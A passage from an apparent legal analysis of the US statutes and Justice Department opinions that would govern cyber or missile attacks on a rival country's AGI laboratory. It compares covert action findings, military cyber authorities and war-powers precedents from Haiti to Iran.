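| Who receives notice | The intelligence committees, or only the Gang of Eight | The armed services and appropriations committees |

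A president mainly worried about objections from Congress would prefer the military route, because no member has to be told until after the operation. If leaks were the greater worry, the president might prefer a finding, because telling eight people is less risky than telling four committees.

### The rules for military cyber operations

For years, officials disagreed over whether secret cyber operations could count as traditional military activities. In a defense act for fiscal 2012, Congress affirmed that the Pentagon may conduct offensive cyber operations, at the president's direction, "to defend our Nation, Allies and interests". Chesney doubted that this wording gives standing permission for Case 2, although it can be read that way. The negotiators' explanation dealt mainly with how to classify cyber operations, and "offensive" could mean striking first within a fight that is defensive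 overall. Congress also made the authority subject to the War Powers Resolution.

In 2018 the negotiators of the annual defense act complained that, outside areas of active hostilities, the Pentagon could propose only cyber operations that it was willing to conduct openly from traceable computers. They blamed the executive branch for having "squandered years in interagency deliberations". Congress provided in section 394 of title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity", so it needs no presidential finding.

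To qualify, an operation must have the approval of the president or the secretary of defense, and the government must intend to keep it secret. It must also fall into at least one of three groups:

- It is part of a military plan that the president or the secretary approved in anticipation of hostilities, "or as directed by the President or the Secretary".
- It deters or defends against attacks or malicious cyber activity against the United States or the Pentagon's systems.
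- It supports what the military calls information-related capabilities.

The phrase "or as directed" is important for Case 2 because, read broadly, it makes a direct order enough, even without a plan for hostilities. Congress supported this reading when it affirmed, in the same section, that cyber operations may take place "short of hostilities" and in areas where no hostilities are occurring. Read narrowly, the phrase still requires the order to concern a military operation plan. Under either reading, Cyber Command does not need the government to acknowledge a larger operation, which was the weak point for isolated sabotage.

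Section 394 classifies operations, but Congress specified that it does not authorize any particular one or alter the War Powers Resolution. The secretary may conduct the operations "when appropriately authorized", and they must defend the United States and its allies. Congress did not define defense, and officials would surely argue that it includes stopping a rival from reaching AGI.

Under section 395 of title 10, the secretary of defense has 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation" to send the defense committees of both chambers a written notice of it. The term covers an operation meant to have a cyber effect on a country with which US forces are not in hostilities, or not in publicly acknowledged ones, if officials find a medium or high risk of collateral damage, lost intelligence, political retaliation or unwanted detection. A cyber operation that damaged a rival's largest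 AI data center would meet several of these criteria. Under section 396, the secretary must also notify the committees within 48 hours after the armed forces use as a weapon a cyber capability that a military department has approved for that use under international law. Neither requirement applies to covert action, which has its own reporting rules.

Presidents also regulate cyber operations through classified directives, which they can change without telling the public. In response, Congress used the fiscal 2020 defense act to require the secretary to notify the armed services committees within 15 days of receiving any delegated presidential authority over cyber operations. The secretary must also notify them within 15 days of approving each concept of operations under that authority, including its objectives and a list of countries. As of the end of 2024, Congress had last amended section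 394 in 2018 and section 395 in January 2021. A lawyer advising on Case 2 in late 2026 would have to check later defense acts and the president's current directive, because either could have changed who may approve the operation.

### What triggers section 1642

Congress went further in section 1642 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which allows the president or the secretary of defense to order Cyber Command to act against Russia, China, North Korea or Iran. The Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Urges Cyber Ops Against Russia, Others* presented the section as a rebuke to the Trump administration for "passivity". Since China is the most likely target of an operation against a foreign AI program, a president might hope that section 1642 already authorizes one.

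Congress's advance approval for military cyber operations does not cover AI development by itself. The president or the secretary must first determine that Russia, China, North Korea, or Iran "is conducting an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the government or people of the United States. A company that trains a model in its own data center is not attacking anybody in cyberspace. The campaign must already be in progress, so the president cannot rely on what the finished model might do, even if Beijing announced that it would reach AGI next week.

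The question is harder if the rival is also hacking American targets, for example if Chinese intelligence has spent a year stealing model files from American AI companies. Congress did not define "attacks", but it included attempts to influence elections, so the word reaches beyond physical damage and might cover systematic theft. The section permits only "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat, and deter such attacks". That would justify disabling the thieves' servers. Shutting down a data center because it trains a rival model has a different purpose, though a lawyer might argue that it would deter future theft.

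If the data center itself ran the hacking, the argument would be much stronger. Disabling it would disrupt the attacks directly, and interrupting training would be a side effect. Proportionality would still be a problem, because shutting down the country's most important computing site for weeks is a large response to anything but a serious hacking campaign.

In December 2022 Congress passed a similar provision without the list of countries. It covers attacks by any foreign power on the US government or critical infrastructure, and only the president can determine that its condition is met. The condition is otherwise nearly the same, and building AI does not meet it either.

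Failing to meet section 1642 does not make Case 2 illegal, because Congress provided that the section does not limit the secretary's authority to conduct cyber operations. But the president cannot then argue that Congress approved the operation, and must rely on the powers of the office.

### Waxman's argument that cyberattacks are rarely war

Those powers may be enough if a cyberattack is not an act of war in the first place, as Waxman argues in his 2020 essay *Cyberattacks and the Constitution*. He defines a cyberattack as the use of computer code to disrupt, degrade, destroy or manipulate computer systems or the information on them, which covers both Case 1 and Case 2. He argues that the Constitution treats war differently from other dealings with foreign countries mainly because war puts American lives at risk and can provoke a violent response. Someone attacking from a keyboard faces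 almost no physical danger, and the evidence so far suggests that cyberattacks provoke armed retaliation less often than bombs do. Waxman cites crisis simulations and surveys, as well as reports that the United States chose to hit Iranian systems with cyberattacks in 2019 partly because missiles seemed more likely to cause escalation.

So he would presume that a cyberattack is not an exercise of war powers. He compares it to other things that presidents do:

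- *Military activity short of force.* In 1941 Robert Jackson, then attorney general, concluded that the president could order US forces to train British pilots.
- *Diplomacy with a threat behind it*, such as flying over an enemy's territory to show that it is vulnerable.
- *Intelligence work*, including physical sabotage. Waxman says that Stuxnet came closer than most cyberattacks to an exercise of war powers but looked even more like past sabotage by intelligence agencies.
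- *Interference with foreign commerce*, a subject that the Constitution gives to Congress.

Waxman thinks Congress can regulate all of these activities and already does so effectively for cyber operations. The Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* likewise credits "recurring and constructive congressional engagement" for the rules on cyber operations.

Waxman's argument works well for Case 1, which breaks nothing and may never come to light, but it is weaker for Case 2. He was writing mainly about "Defend Forward", the Pentagon's policy of disrupting hostile hackers inside foreign networks. One of his reasons for giving presidents latitude is that such operations go on constantly, so Congress could not vote on each one. Congress could vote on Case 2, which is a single planned attack on one site. The evidence on escalation also fits Case 2 less well, because it comes from simulations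 and from attacks on less important targets. A government that believes AGI will decide its future might treat the loss of its main data center like the loss of a missile base.

Waxman also concedes that political checks on cyberattacks are weak because the public cannot see them, and that an attack with severe physical effects might count as force under the Constitution. The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that the department uses the same legal analysis for cyber operations as for all others, including those that amount to a use of force. Under that approach, the government would assess Case 2 by what it breaks and what might follow, and calling it "cyber" would not change the analysis.

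### Case 2 under military command

In Case 2, the approval and notice requirements therefore depend on the means of attack and who commands it. Cyber Command would be operating in cyberspace even though the attack ruined a cooling system, so section 394 should apply if the attack has a defensive purpose. The secretary of defense could approve it without the president, unless a presidential directive reserved the decision. The attack would not require a finding, and the defense committees would learn of it up to two days after it ended. Whether Congress had to vote, however, depends more on the damage and the risk of escalation than on the weapon.

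Cyber Command could carry out Case 1 on the same terms, so a president who wanted to corrupt a rival's model could avoid the covert action statute. Oddly, the more damaging operation needs no more approval than the subtle one. Section 395 treats them somewhat differently, since an undetectable change to training data might be low-risk enough not to require the 48-hour notice. The committees would then hear about it in a quarterly briefing.

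No comparable shortcut exists for missiles. If the president wanted to destroy a data center, as in Cases 3 and 4, without ever admitting it, military lawyers would have to rely on the 1991 test, which requires, among other things, that the larger operation be open. An isolated strike that the government meant to deny forever would probably need a finding, even if the Air Force carried it out.

### Orders that wait for a trigger

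A president might try to approve an operation in advance, because a rival's breakthrough could leave only hours to act or come when the president is unreachable. For example, a finding or military order could provide that if the director of national intelligence certifies that a particular laboratory has started a training run above a stated size, Cyber Command will disable the data center's cooling system. The condition might be met months after the president signs. The order is valid only if the president made the required decision when signing it and did not leave that decision to the director.

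Congress banned retroactive findings for covert action but put no comparable limit on findings made in advance. Chesney reports that after the 1974 law on covert action, the intelligence committees accepted "omnibus" findings, which approved whole categories of activity in advance, but only for minor operations. They still expected a specific finding where the risk was high or exposure could embarrass the United States. Sabotage of a rival's leading AI laboratory would be high-risk, so a finding would at least have to name the target and the method.

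The statute requires the president to determine that the operation "is necessary", in the present tense. The better reading is that the president can determine in March that sabotage is necessary in defined circumstances, although a skeptic could object that it is not necessary yet because the rival has not done anything. Courts have accepted the same reasoning about legislation. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff law that required the president to end duty-free treatment for countries that taxed American goods unfairly. The Court held that Congress had made the decision and the president only identified when the condition existed.

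That reasoning depends on a condition that somebody can check, such as whether the laboratory has switched on more than 500,000 chips at a particular site, though spies may get even that wrong. Experts disagree about what counts as being close to AGI, so if the approval depends on that, whoever makes the judgment is in effect deciding whether to attack. The president hands over more of the decision as the condition becomes vaguer.

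#### What the president can delegate

Section 301 of title 3 of the U.S. Code lets the president authorize the head of a department or agency, or an official whose post requires Senate confirmation, to perform any function that the law gives the president. The president must make the delegation in writing and publish it in the Federal Register, and remains responsible for what the official does. Section 302 excludes functions that Congress has forbidden the president to delegate.

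Congress did not expressly forbid delegation of covert action findings, but the case against it is strong. The committees' leaders must receive a copy of the finding "signed by the President". Chesney explains that findings were required to stop presidents from denying knowledge of operations that went wrong, and a delegated finding would let them do so again. Section 301 also requires delegations to be published, which makes it a poor tool for secret sabotage. So the president has to sign the finding, but can leave it to the director of national intelligence to confirm that the trigger has occurred.

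A military order is easier to make conditional, because no statute requires a presidential determination in a set form. Commanders in chief have long told subordinates what to do if the enemy acts. After September 11, the military's standing order on al Qaeda apparently specified which operations in which countries needed approval from the president or the secretary of defense. But Congress had authorized force against al Qaeda, which it has not done for any AI laboratory.

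The legal justification can also lapse before the trigger condition is met. OLC's judgment in March that the attack would stay below the level of war may be wrong by September if the rival has put its nuclear forces on alert, or if an ally's engineers have started working at the site. A claim of self-defense is even less likely to hold, since nobody can say in March that an attack by the rival will be imminent in September. A careful order would expire after a few weeks, require a new legal review and make officials try to reach the president before acting.

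#### Eisenhower and the standing rules of engagement

The most dramatic precedent is President Eisenhower's May 1957 authorization, which let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons without a specific decision from him if an attack left no time to obtain one. Detailed instructions followed in 1959, and the documents remained secret for about forty years.

The episode shows that a president approved the gravest military decision in advance, subject to conditions, and trusted subordinates to recognize when those conditions were met. It does not show that a president may use the same method to start a conflict. Eisenhower's commanders were to respond to an attack, which is where presidential power is strongest. Because the arrangement was secret, no court tested it and the public had no chance to object, so it is weaker evidence of what the Constitution allows than of presidential practice.

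The military's standing rules of engagement are a more ordinary example of advance approval. They give every unit commander the right and duty to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning a threat of imminent force. Commanders don't need to ask the White House first. Senior officials can also declare a foreign force hostile, which lets US troops attack it without waiting for it to threaten them.

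These rules show that it is routine to approve deadly force in advance and leave its use to a junior officer's judgment. But a training run is neither a hostile act nor a threat of imminent force in the ordinary military sense. Officials could get around this by declaring the rival's data center a hostile target, but that would itself be a decision to attack, for which the president would need legal authority.

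#### Could a machine give the approval?

Chesney asked in 2013 whether approval for a computer operation had to come from the president or could be delegated to other officials "or perhaps even automated", but he did not discuss automation further. Automated approval is a practical question for an attack on an AI program, because software could monitor a rival's power use or network traffic and release malicious code within seconds of a sign that the decisive run had begun.

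Whether the president's advance approval covers an automated operation probably depends on how much the software decides. If the president has approved the target, the code and a measurable trigger, a program that detects the trigger works much like a mine or a timer, and the decision is still the president's. The covert action statute does not require a person to start the operation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it expressly excludes cyber capabilities, so it would constrain an automated missile strike in Case 3 or 4 more than an automated version of Case 2.

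A system that weighed the evidence and concluded that a rival was near AGI would be making the determination that Congress assigned to the president, or giving the approval that section 394 assigns to the president or the secretary of defense. Section 301 permits delegation only to officials, so the president could not use it to delegate that judgment to software. An attack based on a false alarm would also be very hard to undo, since the rival's machinery would already be broken while Washington was still finding out that its own program had ordered the attack.

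## When the president may use force without Congress

A finding or a military order determines who must approve an operation and which members of Congress hear about it, but the president still needs the constitutional power to order it without a vote of Congress. Under OLC's two-part test, the operation must serve a national interest that a president could reasonably consider important, and its expected "nature, scope, and duration" must fall short of war in the constitutional sense. War in that sense means fighting serious enough that the Constitution reserves the decision to Congress.

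OLC has not set a clear threshold of troops, days or deaths at which fighting becomes war. According to Just Security, its lawyers usually consider the type of force, whether the opponent is a state, the risk of casualties, the potential for escalation, and the likely duration of the fighting. They developed this approach one operation at a time, so the decisive facts in each opinion are a better guide than the list of factors.

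### How OLC built its test

In September 1994 President Clinton prepared to invade Haiti with up to 20,000 troops, to remove its military rulers and restore the elected government. The rulers agreed to step down after paratroopers had begun loading for the invasion. Walter Dellinger, who ran the Office of Legal Counsel, explained the legal basis to four senators in *Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Haiti* (1994). Congress had already said, in a nonbinding provision, that the president did not need a vote if he first reported certain findings, and Clinton had reported them. Dellinger also argued that the plan complied with the War Powers Resolution and that the operation was not a war, above all because Haiti's legitimate government had consented to it. He thought serious casualties unlikely, whether suffered or inflicted by American troops, and noted that the plan did not involve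 "preparatory bombardment".

A year later Clinton wanted to send 20,000 ground troops to Bosnia to enforce a peace agreement. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Proposed Deployment of United States Armed Forces into Bosnia* (1995) concedes that ground troops are "essentially different, and more problematic" than aircraft or ships. Such troops are hard to withdraw and fighting around them may spread, which could leave Congress without a real choice about going to war. The deciding fact was again that the warring parties had consented, since they had invited the force and guaranteed its safety.

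The United States bombed Libya in March 2011 without the Libyan government's consent, when Muammar Qadhafi's forces were about to retake Benghazi. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) found two national interests in the operation, stability in the region and the credibility of the UN Security Council, which had authorized force to protect civilians. It described war as "prolonged and substantial military engagements" that typically expose American personnel to significant risk over a substantial period. It concluded that the bombing would not be a war requiring Congress's approval because the risk to Americans was low. President Obama planned no ground troops, except perhaps for rescues, and expected few American casualties. The opinion's description of war leaves out casualties on the other side, which Dellinger had taken into account.

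The Syrian opinion covers the strike most like an attack on a data center. On April 13, 2018, the United States fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Trump's *Letter to Congressional Leaders on United States Military Operations in Syria* (2018) lists the first target as a scientific research center. *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (Engel, 2018), signed on May 31, records advice that the Office of Legal Counsel gave before the attack. The deciding fact was that the operation was brief and self-contained. The missiles landed within minutes of each other, no American aircraft entered Syrian airspace, and the military had a fixed list of targets.

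Engel also approved a new national interest, the deterrence of chemical weapons. He knew of no earlier president who had cited it to justify force under domestic law, but he thought it consistent with the interests that others had cited. Syria had killed dozens of people with chemical weapons a week earlier and had used them many times before, whereas no state has done anything comparable with AGI.

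### Defending the country from attack

Presidents also claim an older and narrower power to defend the country against attack. Justice Department lawyers wrote in 1980 that one could once have argued that the Framers meant presidents only to direct wars that Congress had declared. They added that even then, it was clear that a president could use force against a sudden invasion or rebellion without asking Congress first.

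The Supreme Court has said very little on the subject. In Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?*, Goldsmith points to the Prize Cases, which arose from the Civil War. The Court held that when a foreign nation invades, the president is "bound to resist force by force", but it also remarked that a president "has no power to initiate or declare a war". These statements are consistent because once an enemy has started a war, Congress no longer has to decide whether to start one. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether the president's response is too large.

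It is unclear how far this exception to the two-part test extends. During Trump's first term, the Justice Department suggested that the president may take defensive measures to protect "U.S. persons" without the usual limits, a claim whose scope Anderson calls uncertain. According to Goldsmith, OLC has applied the "nature, scope, and duration" limit to other kinds of self-defense. The executive branch has widened its idea of defense to include protecting deployed troops, allies and partner forces, and preventing expected attacks. In 2023 Goldsmith concluded that a president could justify almost any use of force in the Middle East this way.

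A rival country's laboratory that trains a model has not invaded anyone, so the Prize Cases do not help a president in any of the four cases. But if that country answered American sabotage by firing on American ships, the president could use the defensive power to respond without a vote in Congress, even though the United States had started the exchange. A small first operation could therefore lead to a large war in which each step looked lawful.

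### The 2002 Iraq opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel made its broadest statement about attacking another country's technology before the Iraq War. *Authority of the President Under Domestic and International Law* (October 23, 2002) concluded that President George W. Bush could use force against Iraq on his own constitutional authority to protect national interests, and that statutes passed in 1991 and 2001 added to that authority.

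Under the passage Goldsmith quotes, if the president concluded that Iraq's development of weapons of mass destruction "might endanger our national security", because Iraq might aim them at the United States or use them to destabilize its region, he could order force "to destroy its WMD capability" or order a change of regime. The passage sets no limit on the length or scale of the fighting. A lawyer could replace the weapons with AGI and have an argument for Cases 2, 3 and 4.

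The passage is weaker authority than it seems, because Bush had signed a law authorizing force against Iraq a week earlier and did not have to rely on OLC's claim that he could act without one. In 2021 Goldsmith and Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, asked OLC to withdraw the opinion as "extreme, indefensible", noting that the office had never relied on it again, but OLC did not withdraw it.

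The same opinion mentions an earlier attack on a technology program, the missile strike President George H. W. Bush ordered in January 1993 to destroy a nuclear facility near Baghdad. Bush said that Iraq could use the facility again for weapons. He relied on Security Council resolutions that followed the Gulf War, which Congress had authorized in 1991, but a president attacking an AI program would have no such resolutions or authorization from Congress.

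### The Venezuela opinion

On December 22, 2025, officials at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) heard the plan to capture Nicolás Maduro. They had to decide whether the president could order troops to help law enforcement officers seize him and bring him to the United States for trial. They signed their opinion the next day, and the department published it, heavily redacted, ten days after the operation.

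To show that the operation served the national interest, Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, cited the severity of Maduro's alleged crimes, the likelihood that he would resist arrest, the need to protect civilians, and the risk that the arrest would fail without military help. Just Security reports that Gaiser also conceded that criminal law enforcement had never before been the constitutional basis for using force to seize a foreign leader in his own country.

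The second part of the test was harder. Gaiser acknowledged that the plan used the forces "most likely to require congressional approval: boots on the ground", but called that fact "not dispositive". The strike force included more than 150 aircraft and soldiers from Delta Force, an Army special operations unit, and it would pass as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites. Gaiser nevertheless thought it unlikely that even "the full loss of the strike force" would produce the sustained casualties of a constitutional war. For comparison, he cited the 40,934 American casualties in Vietnam and, according to Anderson, also referred to the second Iraq War.

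Just Security calls the Vietnam comparison odd, because the losses there led Congress to pass the War Powers Resolution. If war in the constitutional sense began only near that level of losses, the president could start almost any conflict alone. In his opinion on Haiti, Dellinger had asked about "substantial casualties", a much lower bar than Vietnam.

Gaiser called the risk of escalation "the most difficult part of the analysis". The lawyers had asked whether heavy American losses, or disorder in Venezuela after Maduro's removal, might draw the United States into a longer fight. Officials "assured" them that no contingency plan existed for either event, so Gaiser gave these risks no weight. In 2018, by contrast, Engel had treated the military's plans to limit casualties and avoid a clash with Russia as support for the president's authority. Gaiser's approach gives officials a reason to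 avoid planning for heavy losses or disorder, since a written plan might make the operation legally count as a war.

Gaiser's final wording, that the president "likely could conclude" the operation fell short of war, leaves the president to decide the legal question as well as the facts. Engel, by contrast, had stated OLC's own judgment that the Syrian strikes did not amount to war.

Gaiser also made several admissions about the threat from Venezuela:

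- Nobody had given the lawyers intelligence that weapons shipments involving Iran and Venezuela would "imminently be used to attack the United States".
- Military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces, so OLC did not consider the threat sufficient to justify an attack on Venezuela itself.
- The intelligence was "somewhat contradictory" about Maduro's ties to the armed groups that the administration said it was fighting.
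- Venezuela's aggressive military moves, such as buzzing American ships, followed a US naval buildup.

These admissions left the president without a claim of self-defense, so the operation rested on his general power to protect national interests. A president would have to rely on the same power to attack an AI program that does not yet threaten anyone.

The table compares the Venezuelan operation with the four earlier ones. Each of the earlier opinions had at least one strong reason for calling the operation less than war, but the Venezuelan operation combined the features that Dellinger and his successors had treated as warning signs.

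| Operation | Ground troops | Bombing or missiles | Consent | Security Council backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiti, 1994 | Up to 20,000 | None planned before the landing | Legitimate government | Yes |
| Bosnia, 1995 | 20,000 | Earlier strikes, before the peace agreement | The warring parties | Yes |
| Libya, 2011 | None, except possible rescues | More than 600 missiles and guided bombs | No | Yes |
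| Syria, 2018 | None | 105 missiles | No | No |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Special operations forces | Yes, to prepare for the raid | No | No |

*Military Action and Venezuela*, from the pro-administration America First Policy Institute, argues that the raid was not an act of war because it left no sustained American presence in Venezuela. The raid ended within hours, but OLC's test concerns what the president could expect beforehand. An Associated Press report in Newsday quoted the opinion as predicting enough armed resistance to require military protection for the arrest team, though the administration's lawyers still judged an all-out war unlikely. Republican leaders in Congress said nobody had told them about the raid in advance, and Senate Republicans then voted down a resolution to limit further attacks.

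Maurer (2026) criticizes Gaiser's reasoning in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to whether it is true. Gaiser said that the Constitution defined the president's authority but, on Maurer's account, cited only OLC's opinions on Libya and Syria to explain what the Constitution means. Maurer does not claim that the conclusion must be wrong. But if OLC treats its own approvals as the main evidence of what the law allows, each approval makes the next one easier.

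### The Barr opinion and the UN Charter

Gaiser avoided deciding whether the raid violated the UN Charter by relying on a 1989 opinion by William Barr, who then led OLC. Gaiser cited it extensively, according to KEYT. The opinion was about whether the FBI could arrest people in other countries, and Barr concluded that domestic law does not require the president to obey the Charter's ban on force.

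The executive branch holds that neither customary international law nor a "non-self-executing" treaty limits the president's domestic authority to use force. Anderson describes this view as longstanding and heavily contested. A non-self-executing treaty is one that courts will not enforce until Congress passes a law to carry it out, and the executive branch considers the UN Charter such a treaty.

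Ryan Goodman, as Just Security summarizes him, objects that Barr confused whether a judge can enforce a treaty with whether it binds the president, since a treaty can bind the president even if judges have no power to enforce it. The Constitution requires the president to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed", and Goodman counts treaties among those laws. Maurer adds that Gaiser never explained why cases about FBI arrests should govern an operation with a naval armada and fleets of military aircraft.

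Goodman's first objection seems sound. Many constitutional duties bind presidents even though no court will enforce them, including, in practice, much of the duty to ask Congress before going to war. OLC's position is also lopsided. In its opinions on Bosnia and Libya, the office counted the Security Council's credibility as a national interest supporting the president's power, but it does not let the Charter reduce that power.

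If Barr is right, a president who wanted to bomb a data center in a neutral country (Case 4) could concede that the attack violated the Charter and still have domestic authority to order it. The United States would be answerable to the other country, but the officers who carried out the order would have OLC's approval.

### The strikes on Iran

The closest modern precedents for attacking a foreign technology program are the two American attacks on Iran. In June 2025 the United States joined an Israeli campaign and struck three nuclear sites with 30,000-pound bombs dropped by stealth bombers and cruise missiles fired from a submarine. It then pressed Israel into a ceasefire.

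In a letter to Congress, which Goldsmith reproduced in Executive Functions, President Trump said he had acted to advance vital national interests and in collective self-defense of Israel "by eliminating Iran's nuclear program". The letter closely followed OLC's test. Trump emphasized that the strike was limited, did not target Iranian troops, involved no American ground forces, and was planned to limit the risk of escalation. Goldsmith thought existing OLC opinions could justify the strike.

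On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, after what Anderson called one of the largest regional military buildups in recent memory. An opening strike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 40 senior security officials. Trump called the operation "massive and ongoing" and warned that Americans might die. By March 3, about six American service members had been killed, and Iran was attacking military and civilian targets around the region.

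The administration sent Congress its legal explanation on March 2. According to the passage Anderson quotes, the strikes were meant to protect American forces in the region, protect the United States itself, advance vital national interests such as shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and defend allies, including Israel. Trump cited his constitutional authority as commander in chief and chief executive to conduct foreign relations, but no statute. The passage lists missile sites, mine-laying capabilities, air defenses and command centers as targets. It does not list nuclear sites, although Trump and Israeli military officials had emphasized Iran's nuclear and missile programs when the war began.

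OLC had not published an opinion on either attack when the war started. Just Security noted then that the administration had released only one memorandum on the use of force, the one on Venezuela. On March 3 Anderson still had to infer from that memorandum how the administration would probably defend the war. He expected its lawyers to point out that the campaign relied on aircraft rather than ground troops and American losses remained far below those in Vietnam. Once the fighting passed 60 days, the dispute turned to the War Powers Resolution.

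The June 2025 strike is a much better precedent for a president considering Case 4 than the 2026 war. But Trump could invoke the defense of an ally and of American forces, because Israel was already fighting Iran and Iranian-backed groups had used force against American troops for years. An attack on an AI program would lack these advantages. A single strike also may not be enough. Eight months after the June strike, which was meant to eliminate Iran's nuclear program, officials again cited that program as a main reason for a much larger war.

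### Does the test restrain presidents?

Jack Goldsmith thinks the "nature, scope, and duration" standard doesn't constrain presidents. He wrote in Executive Functions that he knew of no episode in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had used it to deny a president authority to use force. The words "prolonged", "significant" and "substantial" leave a president a great deal of room, particularly when the test relies on the president's own prediction. The White House also chooses which facts OLC sees, as Executive Functions' *Does It Matter That the Administration Prepared a Legal Opinion on Venezuela?* explains.

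Goldsmith's point about the record has a partial answer. OLC typically writes up the operations it approves, but Just Security observes that it doesn't write down its refusals. A president who hears in a meeting that a plan would be unlawful may drop it, and the public would never learn of it. The published opinions are therefore a poor guide to how often OLC refuses, though Goldsmith ran the office and would be better placed than most people to know.

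Anderson defends the test on other grounds. He accepts that the executive branch's legal views bind a president only as much as the president wants, and he thinks the Trump administration has reduced the test almost entirely to the danger facing American troops. But he argues that the law still makes some operations easier than others. The June 2025 strike fit the executive branch's earlier positions and caused relatively little controversy at home or abroad, while the 2026 war left Trump more isolated and exposed to more scrutiny.

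The comparison is suggestive, but the 2026 war also killed more people and spread across a region, which would have provoked opposition under any legal theory. The law also did not prevent the war. Anderson's view is more persuasive as an explanation of what kind of force presidents choose. If a lawyer can approve a remote, one-night strike in a day but would hesitate over an invasion, planners have a reason to offer the president the strike. For AI programs, this favors operations like Cases 2 and 4.

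Critics who start from the original meaning of the Constitution reject the test itself. Some of their evidence appears in OLC's own opinions. In 1793 George Washington wrote that "no offensive expedition of importance" could proceed against the Creek Indians until Congress had deliberated and authorized it. In 1801 Thomas Jefferson asked Congress for permission to go "beyond the line of defense" against Tripoli. Goldsmith is confident that the framers would not have thought a president could bomb Iran's nuclear sites alone.

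In response, Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) opinions cite historical practice, including Washington's earlier attack on the Wabash Indians in 1790 and at least 125 occasions on which presidents acted without express authorization from Congress. They also note that when Jefferson described his own navy's surprise attack to Congress, he obscured how offensive it was. Congress has funded a military that can strike anywhere and has seldom restricted its use. Goldsmith adds that originalists themselves disagree about presidential war powers, and that on one plausible reading the main check was meant to be Congress's control of money.

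Many of the precedents were small or defensive operations, so their number is weaker evidence than it seems. Curt Bradley, a law professor whom Goldsmith cites, thinks that past practice supports limited engagements without long fighting or many ground troops. Goldsmith doubts that past practice supports even the June 2025 strike. The oldest court case that OLC relies on is also weak support. Engel cited *Bas v. Tingy* (1800), in which the Supreme Court distinguished full war from limited or "imperfect" war, but Congress had authorized the limited war in that case, as Engel acknowledged in a footnote.

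Members of Congress have made a simpler objection, that Americans would treat foreign missiles landing on American soil as an act of war. After OLC published the Syrian opinion, Savage, a New York Times reporter, quoted Senator Tim Kaine asking whether anyone doubted this. OLC can answer that its test determines which branch of the US government decides whether to use force, and that a foreign country may regard the same strike as war. That answer is coherent, but it exposes a flaw in measuring war by the danger to American troops, because the other country's view of the attack determines whether it shoots back.

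### Whether "a rival is near AGI" is a national interest

A president could almost certainly satisfy the first part of the test. Engel listed the interests that OLC had accepted: protecting American people and property, helping allies, supporting the United Nations, promoting regional stability, reducing humanitarian disasters, and deterring the use and spread of chemical weapons. He wrote that this step was not meant to judge how much the interests were worth, which was more a question of policy than of law. Anderson reads it as requiring only some reasonable basis for a claim.

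A president could most easily justify using force to stop a hostile state from reaching AGI first as protecting Americans from foreign threats. The 2002 Iraq opinion would support this argument because it accepted the danger from weapons still in development as a justification for force. The president could say that AGI would let the rival build new weapons or disable American defenses, and OLC would be unlikely to question that prediction.

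The argument would still be weaker than the one Engel accepted in 2018. He could cite a 1925 treaty against chemical warfare, the 1997 ratification of a treaty banning the weapons, nearly thirty years of emergency declarations by presidents, and repeated Security Council condemnations. No treaty bans AGI, and American companies are trying to build it. The president would have to explain why the danger lies in who builds it first. If OLC accepted that judgment about rivalry, the same reasoning might justify force over almost any important technology in which another country took the lead.

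How close the rival is to AGI matters more for when to act than for whether the interest at stake is important enough to meet the test. If the rival is said to be days from success, that explains why the president cannot wait for a vote. If the estimate were three years, the interest might be just as important, but there would be plenty of time to ask Congress.

### Cases 2, 3 and 4 under the test

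OLC would probably approve Case 4, the missile strike on a rival's data center in a weaker third state, if the president presented it as a single attack. Like the Syrian strikes, it would hit a short list of targets within a few hours, with no American troops on the ground. Dellinger's opinion on Haiti cited a law review note that excluded from "war" some interventions in weak countries where "a severe contest at arms with another nation" was unlikely. The legal argument would be stronger if the host government consented to the strike.

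Repeated strikes are the main danger to the legal argument in Case 4. Engel emphasized that the Syrian operation did not serve an open-ended goal, and the defense secretary had called it "a one-time shot". Stopping an AI program is much closer to an open-ended goal, because one attack would probably only delay it. The president might need a second strike and then a third, and by then OLC would have to consider whether the strikes amounted to a prolonged engagement. The lawyers would also need to know who works at the site, because killing the rival's engineers would make retaliation more likely. In Syria, planners chose targets and times to avoid killing Russian soldiers.

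Case 2, the cyber operation against the rival's own data center, would put no American personnel in physical danger, and the initial damage would be limited. Given what OLC currently emphasizes, both facts strongly favor presidential authority. The risk of escalation weighs against it. In 2018, OLC concluded that a clash with Russia was unlikely partly because the United States had used its ordinary military channel with Russia to keep the two sides' forces apart. A president who wants to hide American responsibility cannot warn the rival beforehand. The president would probably still have authority in Case 2, but the lawyers should want better evidence about the rival's likely reaction than they would need for a small country.

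Case 3, missiles on a nuclear-armed state's soil, looks just like Syria only if one considers the first night alone. Engel wrote that OLC did not measure the Syrian engagement "based solely upon the contours of the first strike", but also considered whether the attack could grow into a wider conflict with Syria, Russia or Iran. He approved the strikes after officials advised that escalation was unlikely and he had reviewed material that supported their view. The United States had avoided Russian forces, and Russia was not the target.

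Those reassurances would be missing in Case 3. The nuclear power would be the target, and it would lose something its leaders might consider essential to its survival as a great power. None of the opinions on Haiti, Bosnia, Libya, Syria, Iraq or Venezuela approved an attack on a nuclear-armed state's territory, so OLC would have no close precedent to cite.

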